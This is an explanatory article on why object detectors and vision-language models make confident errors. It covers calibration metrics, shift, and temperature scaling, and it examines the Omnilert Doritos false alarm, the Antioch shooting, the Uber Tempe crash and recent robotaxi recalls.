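A program that uses a caption also needs to distinguish mentioning an object from claiming that it is present. If the model correctly describes "a ramp for wheelchair users" and the software at a crossing searches the caption for the word "wheelchair", the system will report a wheelchair user who isn't there and keep the light green unnecessarily.

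### Driving questions without a usable image

A model may give an answer suggested by the preceding text even when the image contains no evidence for it. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tests this with DriveBench, a set of about 20,000 questions on driving scenes that cover perception, prediction, planning and vehicle behaviour. Twelve vision-language models answered the questions with clean images, images degraded in various ways, and no image. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or cues in the question, especially when the image was degraded or missing.

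Uneven test data helped to hide this behaviour. Suppose a test asks what the car ahead is doing, and in 80% of the scenes it is driving straight on. A model that is given black frames and always answers "going straight" is right 80% of the time. If fog lowers a working model's accuracy from 85% to 80%, it seems robust, although it may have stopped using the image. Running the same questions without any image shows how much of the score the model can get from the text alone.

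## Why are these errors often made with high confidence?

If the detector at the crossing labels a delivery robot "wheelchair user" with a score of 0.9, a developer can see that the score was too high. But if it misses a real wheelchair user, it returns no box and therefore no score to check, and the crossing light operates as if the kerb were empty.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers usually compute it over the detections a model returned, so misses don't affect it. Suppose 100 wheelchair users pass a crossing and the detector makes 50 reports, each with a score of 0.8. If 40 reports are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated, although it missed 60 people. If it instead makes only 25 reports at 0.8 and 20 are correct, it misses 80 people and is still perfectly calibrated.

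### Comparing scores with results

The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Can We Trust You?* (2019) applies to a detector for driverless cars. A developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence score and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct predictions. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A model is overconfident where its scores exceed its accuracy.

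The most common version for detectors, D-ECE, uses precision at a fixed overlap cut-off:

D-ECE = Σ (n_j / n) × |average score in bin j − precision in bin j|

Here n_j is the number of detections in bin j and n is the total across all bins. For example, if one bin has 60 detections with an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 are correct, while another has 40 with an average confidence of 0.6 and 24 are correct, the gaps between confidence and the fraction correct are 0.1 and 0. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of detections gives a D-ECE of 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

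D-ECE does not account for how closely a correct box fits its object. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If 80% of the detections in a bin are correct and those boxes have an average IoU of 0.75, the scores should average 0.6. The paper calls this measure localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) and computes it for each class before averaging.

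With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, LaECE still sets the target score at zero for a box with an IoU of 0.48, although the box shows roughly where the object is. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) propose LaECE0, which drops the cut-off and compares scores directly with IoU, which is zero for a box that matches nothing. A companion measure, LaACE0, averages the absolute difference between score and IoU over individual detections.

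Since none of these measures covers misses, Kuzucu and colleagues report a second figure next to them, the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error:

LRP = (false reports + misses + Σ(1 − IoU)) / (false reports + misses + matches)

The sum runs over the matched boxes. If a detector finds three of five wheelchair users, each at an IoU of 0.8, and makes one false report, LRP is (1 + 2 + 0.6) / 6, or 0.6. In the paper's tests on COCO, the detector Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects. Its confidence scores differed from the IoU by 19.3 points on average, but that average excludes the 22.7% of objects it missed.

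*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) counts missed objects in the calibration error. Each missed object is entered as a prediction of "background" with a probability of 1, so 60 missed wheelchair users become 60 wrong predictions with full confidence. This matches how the crossing light behaves. The method also treats a person whose box scored just under the threshold the same as a person for whom the detector produced no box.

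### Choices that change the verdict

Many papers compute D-ECE on detections scoring above 0.3 but AP on the 100 highest-scoring detections per image, so the two metrics cover different sets of detections. Kuzucu and colleagues show that the choice of threshold can change which method ranks best. *Cal-DETR* (2023) presents a way to train Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, for better calibration. This method had the lowest D-ECE of those compared at a threshold of 0.3, but a simple rescaling of the ordinary detector's scores did better at all other thresholds.

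A fixed threshold also suits some detectors more than others. Oksuz and colleagues found that LRP was lowest at a threshold of about 0.30 for the detector ATSS and about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At those thresholds, each detector returned about six detections per image. A score of 0.5 is therefore fairly high for ATSS and low for Faster R-CNN.

Without a threshold, worthless detections can make a model look better calibrated. ATSS returned an average of 86.4 detections per COCO image, while the images contain an average of 7.3 real objects. When Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes, each one pixel in size with a score of zero, LaECE fell while AP stayed the same. For example, if seven detections each have a calibration gap of 0.2, adding 93 dummies with no gap lowers the average error from 0.2 to 0.014.

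Averaging D-ECE over several overlap cut-offs causes another problem. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a cut-off of 0.5, where its ideal score is 1, and wrong at 0.75, where its ideal score is 0. For a score p, the average error is

[(1 − p) + p] / 2 = 0.5

whatever p is. Kuzucu and colleagues make this criticism of *Beyond Classification* (2023), which nonetheless has a useful result that doesn't depend on it: two detectors with the same AP on medium-sized objects differed in calibration.

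For very small objects, the IoU cut-off itself becomes a source of error. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU is unreliable at that scale. A box 6 pixels wide and 12 tall that sits 3 pixels to one side has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as wrong. The same shift on a box ten times as wide and tall leaves an IoU of 0.90. A calibrator for a small-object detector is therefore trained on labels that mark some correct detections as errors.

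Poor training can also be mistaken for a basic flaw in the detector. *Cal-DETR* reports a calibration error (D-ECE, where lower is better) of 13.8 for standard Deformable DETR and 8.4 for its own method on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both detectors four times as long and on larger images, the error fell to 2.9 for standard Deformable DETR and 4.0 for Cal-DETR.

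### How an average hides the rare class

A detector might give a score of 0.90 to 1,000 detections of common classes and 10 of rare ones. If 910 of the common detections and 3 of the rare ones are correct, the detector is right on 913 of 1,010 detections, or 90.4%.

| Detections | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 1,000 | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| Rare, 10 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
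| Pooled, 1,010 | 90% | 90.4% | 0.4 points |

The pooled gap is smaller than the gap for the common classes alone because slight underconfidence on common objects cancels severe overconfidence on rare ones. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average gap of 30.5 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between score and accuracy, even with only ten detections. If a score of 0.90 were accurate for the rare classes, three or fewer correct detections out of ten would occur about once in 100,000 tests. The size of the gap is much less certain, since the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

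Measuring each class separately exposes the problem but adds noise. Suppose a bin holds a single detection that scores 0.9 and has a 90% chance of being correct. The gap between score and outcome is 0.1 if the detection is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong, so the expected gap is 0.18 even though the score is perfectly calibrated. Finer measures leave even fewer detections in each bin. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) sorts detections by the position and size of the box as well as by score. Using five bins for each of these five quantities gives 3,125 cells, but LVIS has only a handful of test objects for a typical rare class.

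This makes results on LVIS hard to interpret. Kuzucu and colleagues measured a LaECE0 of 25.2 for an ordinary detector there and 25.0 for one trained with seesaw loss, although seesaw loss raised AP from 27.1% to 31.8%. Adjusting the scores on separate images reduced the errors to about 17, compared with 7 to 9 for the detectors they adjusted on COCO. The difference is probably due partly to real overconfidence on rare classes and partly to noise from nearly empty bins, but the averages over all classes don't separate the two.

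### Overconfidence built in by training and clean-up

Some high scores are a direct result of measures against missed objects. DETR, the predecessor of Deformable DETR, by default multiplies the training loss for background by 0.1, so that the many empty regions don't swamp the objects. With a weight w on background, and a share q of similar-looking regions that contain the object, the average loss is

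−q log p − w(1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q / (q + w(1 − q)). If half of the regions contain the object and w is 0.1, the best score in training is 0.91. The detector reports such objects with 91% confidence and is right half of the time.

Huseljic and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of DETR with higher background weights. Calibration improved, and mAP rose slightly. With only giraffes and elephants as classes, the best weight was 8.6, whereas the formula predicts 1, so the default weight cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. With ten traffic classes, calibration also got worse once the weight passed a best value. These results are averages over a few common classes, and a higher background weight might still push a rare class below its threshold.

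Corrections for rare classes also cause overconfidence. For the half-hidden figure behind the van, logit adjustment gives "wheelchair user" a score 64 percentage points higher than the share of such labels that are correct.

Removing overlapping boxes can add to the overconfidence. In the test with giraffes and elephants, Faster R-CNN's scores for the two animals were too low before the software removed duplicate and low-scoring boxes, and too high afterwards. One likely reason is that real objects get more duplicate boxes than false detections do. Suppose four real objects get five boxes each and four empty places get one box each, all with a score of 0.8. Before the duplicates are removed, 20 of the 24 boxes (83%) are on an object. Afterwards, four of the eight remaining boxes (50%) are, but every score is still 0.8.

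### Far from the training data

These causes apply to ordinary images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a large family of networks almost always makes high-confidence predictions on inputs unlike anything in training.

A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is a linear function plus a constant. Now take an input d and multiply it by an ever larger number t. The network has finitely many units, and each switches only finitely many times along this ray, so beyond some value of t nothing switches any more. From there on, the logit of class k is a straight line:

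f_k = a_k t + b_k

The lead of class k over another class j is (a_k − a_j)t + (b_k − b_j). If class k has the steepest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[(a_k − a_j)t + (b_k − b_j)]))

tends to 1. For two classes with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the probability is 55% at t = 1, 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50. Nothing in the input has become better evidence for the class. The only exception is a tie for the steepest slope.

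If a detector's winning class is background, the result is a confident rejection. Other detectors make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and each score tends to 1 if its slope is positive or to 0 if its slope is negative.

The argument explains little about fog or delivery robots, because t cannot grow without limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a mid-grey pixel can only about double in brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. Fog shifts pixel values towards a similar grey, and a photograph of a delivery robot uses the same range of values as any other. A network can still give such images high confidence, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. Many newer detectors also contain attention and normalisation steps that are not piecewise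 linear, so the derivation doesn't apply to them without changes.

Hein and colleagues treat images as a separate, bounded case. For images, they propose a training method that enforces low confidence far from the training data, and they report that it works without raising the error on the original task.

In tests by Oksuz and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO was least confident on the images most foreign to it, nearly the opposite of what a simple reading of the theorem suggests. They gave each image an uncertainty score, the average of 1 minus the confidence over its three most confident detections, and measured how often an image without any listed object scored as more uncertain than an ordinary one. This happened 83.7% of the time with everyday photographs, 97.6% with photographs of plants and animals, and 99.8% with pictures of house numbers. They attribute the low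 confidence to training on background regions, which can outnumber object regions by about 1,000 to 1.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer proposed a different explanation in 2022, the familiarity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network responds to features it has learned but not to novelty itself. The delivery robot's wheels raise the score for "wheelchair user", and its unfamiliar parts do not lower it.

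The same mechanism can produce confident misses. An unusual wheelchair that shares few features with the training examples gets low scores for every object class, and the detector classifies it as background with high confidence.

The results of Oksuz and colleagues fit this account, since everyday photographs share more features with COCO's classes than house numbers do. The results of Huseljic and colleagues also fit it. On images without any of COCO's classes, the detectors they tested assigned the unknown objects to background with high probability. They measured uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 1.10 for three equally likely classes and 0.11 if one has 98% and the others 1% each. Entropy was lower for unknown objects than for known ones. Some of that certainty comes from the scoring rule, though, because an unknown object without any matching box is given an entropy of zero.

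Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on look-alikes, and the benefit extended to other unlisted objects. This is a third piece of evidence that shared features caused the errors, although a general lowering of scores could have produced some of this benefit.

The hypothesis does not easily explain the results for the elephant that Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted into a living room. Elephants are one of COCO's 80 classes, and the pasted animal kept its trunk, ears and legs, but the detector missed it in many positions. If familiar features were enough, the elephant should have scored high in every position. A defender could count an elephant's usual surroundings among the familiar features, but the hypothesis predicts very little if anything in the image can be counted as a feature after the fact.

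### When conditions change

The first large studies of calibration under shift concerned image classifiers. Huseljic and colleagues summarise one from 2019, by Ovadia and colleagues, as finding that the uncertainty estimates of various models deteriorated when the data changed. Results for detectors are less uniform. *Cal-DETR* reports the following for an ordinary Deformable DETR trained on Cityscapes:

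| Test images | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 13.8 | 26.8% |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 19.5 | 17.3% |
| BDD-100K, another driving collection | 11.7 | 10.2% |

Fog made the undertrained detector's calibration worse, but its calibration was best on the images where it performed worst. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the fog test with their better-trained version and their own measures. Calibration error (LaECE0) fell from 20.3 to 18.5, while LRP, an error measure that includes misses, rose from 57.2 to 69.4. A detector that returns fewer boxes in fog but gives the remaining ones well-calibrated scores would produce this pattern.

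Whether calibration error rises or falls on new images also depends on whether those images are harder. Huseljic and colleagues tested DETR on photographs from a second collection, measuring calibration error over the probabilities of all classes, including background. For ten traffic classes, the error rose from 0.059 to 0.099 and mAP fell from 48.8% to 38.1%. For giraffes and elephants, the error fell from 0.053 to 0.046, probably because the animals in the second collection were about 50% larger and there were fewer per image. The entropy of the traffic detections, a measure of the detector's own uncertainty, hardly changed even though its scores had become less reliable.

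The clearest recent case of confidence staying high involves vision-language models. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) asked five models 1,117 questions about driving scenes, such as whether an object was present or how many there were. They then added a bright patch of artificial glare to the images and repeated the questions.

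| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | ECE, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 |

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). If that holds for Qwen3.5-9B, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% on images with glare, even though it got far fewer answers right with glare. A system that hands over to a person when confidence drops would have gained nothing from this confidence score. The familiarity hypothesis doesn't predict that confidence would stay high, since glare hides familiar features. It would be easier to explain if the model's answers depended mostly on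 the wording of the question.

Fog, blur and a partly covered lens reduced accuracy less than glare did. On a second set of questions, taken from French driving theory tests, none of the four changed accuracy by more than about two points. The models are also small, with at most 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

A low ECE can mislead too. DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest ECE on the theory questions, at 13.5% with clean images. Mammen and colleagues also tested whether a separate uncertainty score could rank its right answers above its wrong ones. The score achieved 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that is right half of the time and always 50% confident has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

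### Why old calibration data may not help

Developers often use temperature scaling to correct overconfidence after training. This divides every logit by one number, T, fitted on labelled images. Suppose that at the crossing the logit for "wheelchair user" is 3 higher than the logit for the only alternative, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, but such predictions are right 88% of the time. A probability of 88% corresponds to a gap of 2, so T should be 1.5. If fog cuts the accuracy of these predictions to 62%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5, T should be 6. With T still at 1.5, the detector still reports 88%.

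Kuzucu and colleagues tested how the choice of data affects isotonic regression, a correction that replaces each confidence score with an observed accuracy and never assigns a lower accuracy to a higher score. The uncorrected Deformable DETR had a calibration error (D-ECE) of 12.8 on COCO. A correction fitted on COCO images reduced the error to 1.3, while one fitted on Objects365, another collection of everyday photographs, raised it to 14.2.

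A correction fitted on one set of images can still reduce calibration error on another. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on clean Cityscapes images, and it reduced LaECE0 in fog from 18.5 to 10.0. Oksuz and colleagues fitted a straight-line correction on COCO and tested it on Objects365, where LaECE fell from 43.3 to 17.7 for Faster R-CNN but rose from 15.7 to 16.8 for ATSS. Old data seem to help when a detector is badly overconfident on both the old and new images, because that part of the error is the same in both.

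In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, temperature scaling had little effect on calibration error, whether they fitted it on COCO or Objects365. LaECE0 on COCO was 12.7 without it, 12.5 with it fitted on COCO and 12.3 with it fitted on Objects365. Choosing the detection thresholds on Objects365 did more harm, raising LRP from 57.3 to 61.5.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for changed class frequencies. At the hospital entrance, where one in five people uses a wheelchair, the detector gives the half-hidden figure a logit for "wheelchair user" that is 0.68 below its logit for "pedestrian", when it should be 2.53 above. Temperature scaling divides this difference of −0.68 by a positive number, which leaves it negative, so no temperature can raise the probability of "wheelchair user" above 50%. Platt scaling can make the correction because it multiplies the difference by one number and adds another.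 To fit the added number, the city needs labelled detections of wheelchair users from the hospital, and the people the detector missed there provide none.

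## What have these errors looked like in deployed systems?

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, software connected to a security camera alerted school officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, that someone outside Kenwood High School had a gun. The camera had filmed 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had a bag of Doritos and was waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. The software put the probability of a firearm at 90%, according to a lawsuit complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Police arrived nineteen minutes after the alert and approached the students with guns drawn.

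The Virginia company Omnilert makes the software, Gun Detect, which searches video from a school's existing cameras for visible firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools introduced it in 2023. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports over 7,000 connected cameras. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, counted 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner.

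### From alert to armed response

People are supposed to check each alert twice before anyone calls the police:

1. The software flags an object that resembles a firearm.
2. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either drop it or forward it.
3. The district's safety staff validate or cancel the alert.
4. If they validate it, they notify the police.

Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

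At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff took the object for a gun and forwarded the alert. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the original alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

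The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to the police. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

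The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which is helping to represent them, lists Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials as defendants on its page *Omnilert*. The students allege that officers ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them unlawfully, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using this or similar software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on the allegations.

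According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students also claim that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Omnilert told the station it was sorry for what the students went through, but defended sending every possible firearm to human reviewers, saying that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

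### Crisps bag or hand position?

Omnilert and the inspector general explain the false alert differently. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it. He added that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed Allen the same image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

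The inspector general concluded that the bag alone had not triggered the alert, and attributed it to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near the hip or pocket. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the inspector general also cited the item's reflective properties.

Both accounts include the way Allen held the object. Both are plausible because a detector's features also draw on an object's surroundings, and a shiny item at hip height may share several features with a pistol. But neither account, as reported, includes a test of the cause. Someone with access to the software could run it on the same frame with the bag blanked out, and again with the bag visible but the hand in another position. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this kind of test to find out why a detector labelled a cat "zebra".

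The inspector general also found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because a detector can make more errors for one group without using group membership as an input. For example, a dark object might be harder, or easier, to distinguish from a dark hand than from a pale one. To settle the question, investigators would need the false-alarm rate for each group under similar conditions.

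### Under 1% and over 99%

Baltimore County staff received thousands of alerts between November 2023 and November 2025. The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% required the district to notify the police. The lawsuit cites the same report for a stronger claim, that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* repeats that claim.

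The second figure doesn't follow from the first. Matthews notes that some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Suppose that out of 1,000 alerts, eight lead to a call to the police, 150 show replicas that staff deal with themselves, and 842 show phones, umbrellas and other harmless things. Then fewer than 1% of the alerts require police, but nearly 16% show a gun or a replica. Whether a replica counts as a false positive depends on whether the class is "firearm" or "object that looks like a firearm".

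An alert that leads to a police call may still be false. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, includes another case from the same district, at Parkville High School in 2025, in which police responded to a possible gun and found no threat.

Both figures also leave out most of what the software flagged, because Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the flagged objects before they reached the district. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he meant alerts that reached the district, the software would have been flagging about 300 objects a day, since 12 is 4% of 300. His figure would add up to about 8,800 alerts over two years, which fits the inspector general's "thousands".

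### Why nearly every alert can be false

Most alarms from even a very accurate gun detector will be false in a place where guns are very rare. The following example uses a real number of cameras, 9,500, but its other numbers are invented. Suppose people pass through each camera's view 1,000 times a day. That makes 9.5 million sightings a day. If the software raises a false alarm for one sighting in a million, it produces about 9.5 false alarms a day.

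Suppose someone carries a gun visibly past a camera once every 100 days, and the software detects it 90% of the time. Over 100 days, the software would raise 950 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones, so about one alert in a thousand would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could raise only about one false alarm per billion sightings.

This is the label-shift problem from the hospital entrance with a much more extreme ratio, and it also affects scores. If half of the calibration images showed guns, but only one in 1,000 of the images scored in use does, an image with a score of 90% has only a 0.9% probability of showing a gun. The public accounts don't describe how Omnilert calculates its scores, so it is unclear whether this explains the 90% alleged at Kenwood.

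The detector could therefore score well on a benchmark and still send staff hundreds of false alerts for every real one. The 9.5 false alarms a day would be tolerable if staff could reliably check each alert in a few seconds, but not if each alert led directly to an armed response.

### What human review did at Kenwood

After the incident, both Omnilert and the district said the system had worked as intended. In CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, Omnilert describes the system's task as detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review, and the superintendent at the time said much the same. This fairly describes the first few minutes. A detector tuned to miss as few guns as possible will raise false alarms, and the district's reviewers caught this one within two minutes.

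Omnilert's own reviewers did not catch it, however. If the company is right that the image resembled a gun to most people, they faced the same misleading evidence as the software. Two checks on the same picture then let through many more false alarms than two independent checks would. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 4% of false alarms, 0.16% get past both when their errors are independent, but 4% do when the same images always fool both. A reviewer adds more by looking at evidence the detector did not use, such as a longer video, another camera's view or a report from someone at the scene. Omnilert sent the district a short video along with the image, which may have helped district staff reach a different judgement.

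Reviewers also have to reject nearly every alert without rejecting a real gun. In the invented example, reviewers who dismiss 96% of false alarms and keep every real alert reduce the 950 false alarms in 100 days to 38, but only about 2% of the remaining alerts are correct. Staff using such a system have reason to expect that the next alert is false, and might dismiss a real gun too quickly. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warns of the opposite danger, that people trust an automated alert even when the evidence contradicts it. Both could happen in the same district, since a safety officer who sees alerts every day may react very differently from a principal who rarely sees one.

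At Kenwood, the reviewers' correct decision did not stop the response. The alert reached 15 people, and the cancellation arrived as a separate message, so any of them could forward the original image without it. By the time police were on their way, they had a report of a person with a weapon, which sounds the same whether it began with software or a witness.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the training planned for before the launch took place, because the district produced no attendance logs. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. These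 changes would have addressed the failure at Kenwood more directly than training, because they do not depend on a principal noticing a text message.

### Antioch: a shooting without an alert

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, on 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was active at the school but raised no alert.

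The company told Undark, in *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that the gun was not brandished in view of any camera running the detection software. It said there were cameras at the location and that it has since recommended turning on detection for all eligible cameras. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews's summary, the complaint alleges that the system failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has established these claims either.

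If the company's account is correct, the detector made no error in the sense that benchmarks use, because no image it processed showed the gun. For the school, the result was the same as a miss. The chance that the whole system reports a gun is a product:

P(alert reaches staff) = P(gun visible to a covered camera) × P(software detects it, if visible) × P(reviewer forwards it, if detected)

With invented values of 30%, 90% and 95%, the chance is about 26%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 90% recall, and a school board could easily take this to mean that the system catches nine out of ten guns. Raising the software's recall to 99% would increase the overall chance only to 28%. Covering enough cameras to raise the first value from 30% to 60% would increase it to 51%, although no camera placement helps with a gun that stays in a bag until the first shot.

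Other sensors can scan inside bags, but they also miss weapons. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv entry scanners, which use AI to search for weapons, and later attacked a classmate with the knife. Undark reports that the US Federal Trade Commission cited the case in its investigation of Evolv's advertising. Under a 2024 settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims about its products and let schools cancel their contracts. The Utica district replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

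### Why misses are harder to count

When the software raises a false alarm, it saves the image and the time, and a reviewer looks at them. An investigator can count the results two years later, as the inspector general did. A miss produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to open the footage. If a student carries a gun past a camera, shows it to a friend and takes it home again, the miss may never be discovered, which is why the known misses are mostly those followed by an attack.

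Checking footage at random would not find the others. In the invented example, a visible gun appears once in 950 million sightings, so a sample of a million sightings would contain about 0.001 guns on average. It would be better to start with guns discovered in other ways, such as through a tip-off or a search, and check whether the cameras had filmed them. If ten of those guns had been visible on camera and the software had reported six, its recall for that group would be 60%. Its recall for all guns may be different, since students who get caught may carry their guns less carefully than others.

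A school can also test the system by having adults carry replica guns past the cameras outside school hours. The testers then know how many guns the system should detect, but the results apply only to the weapons, distances and lighting they chose, and a few successful trials can't rule out a high miss rate.

Companies usually publish how many objects their systems detected, but not how many they missed. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. This total isn't enough to calculate recall without the number missed, and it doesn't separate real guns from replicas. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody knows yet how well they work in the real world.

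Undark also mentions a clarinet that a system mistook for a gun, one of the false alarms that critics cite. Like the bag at Kenwood, this case became news because people could easily identify the harmless object afterwards and understand the mistake.

### The changing labels of a pedestrian with a bicycle

Accidents with automated vehicles are easier to reconstruct because the vehicle records what its software detected from moment to moment. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

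The car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, so she was about 110 metres away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", and then switched several times between the two. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, it labelled her a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The Safety Board found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

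A benchmark would count each of these labels as a false negative for "pedestrian", and "vehicle" and "bicycle" as invented objects. A wrong label need not have been fatal, since a car should also brake for a bicycle. The greater harm came when the label changed, because the software then stopped using the object's earlier positions to help predict its path. After several of the changes, it treated Herzberg as stationary. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a lane 3.6 metres wide in about 2.6 seconds, so a prediction that ignores the movement soon puts the person in the wrong lane.

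The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause needless hard braking. This measure against invented objects worsened the response to a real one by using up most of the remaining time.

The system failed in perception, prediction and planning. The Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her job was to watch the road and take over if needed, but she was looking at her phone. The Board also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Human review was the safeguard here too, but the operator had seconds to react instead of minutes, and nothing alerted her until it was too late.

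### Recalls and the component at fault

In recalls, manufacturers often attribute crashes by automated vehicles to something other than a failure to detect the object. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise said the car had detected the bus but mispredicted its movement, because it relied on the front section, which was no longer in view, while the rear section ahead of the car was braking. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

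Waymo's recall of February 2024 also concerned prediction. Two of its cars in Phoenix had struck the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software misjudged where the pickup would go. This resembles the problem of rare subtypes, since trucks are common but a truck travelling backwards is unusual, and software could label it correctly and still mispredict its path.

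In June 2024, Waymo recalled its software again after one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to the company, the software had given the pole a low damage score, underestimating the harm of hitting it, and the map didn't include the hard edge of the road there. The software had therefore registered the pole, and the errors were in the map and in the damage score, which affects planning.

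The conditions in which a vehicle failed also do not show which component failed, so Zoox's 2026 recall over heavy smoke and Waymo's over closed freeway lanes cannot be classified as perception errors by their subject alone. Smoke can hide objects from cameras and laser scanners, which is a perception problem, but a vehicle can also detect the smoke and still plan a route through it. At a closed lane, the software might overlook the cones, detect them but fail to infer that they close the lane, or rely on a map that shows the lane as open. Of these three, only overlooking the cones is a missed object.

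### Incidents without denominators

Calculating a false-alarm rate requires the number of times the system could have raised a false alarm, and calculating a miss rate requires the number of objects it should have found. News reports and lawsuits provide neither number. The inspector general's figures come closer, but they cover what happened to alerts in one district. They don't include a rate per person filmed or any information on guns the software missed.

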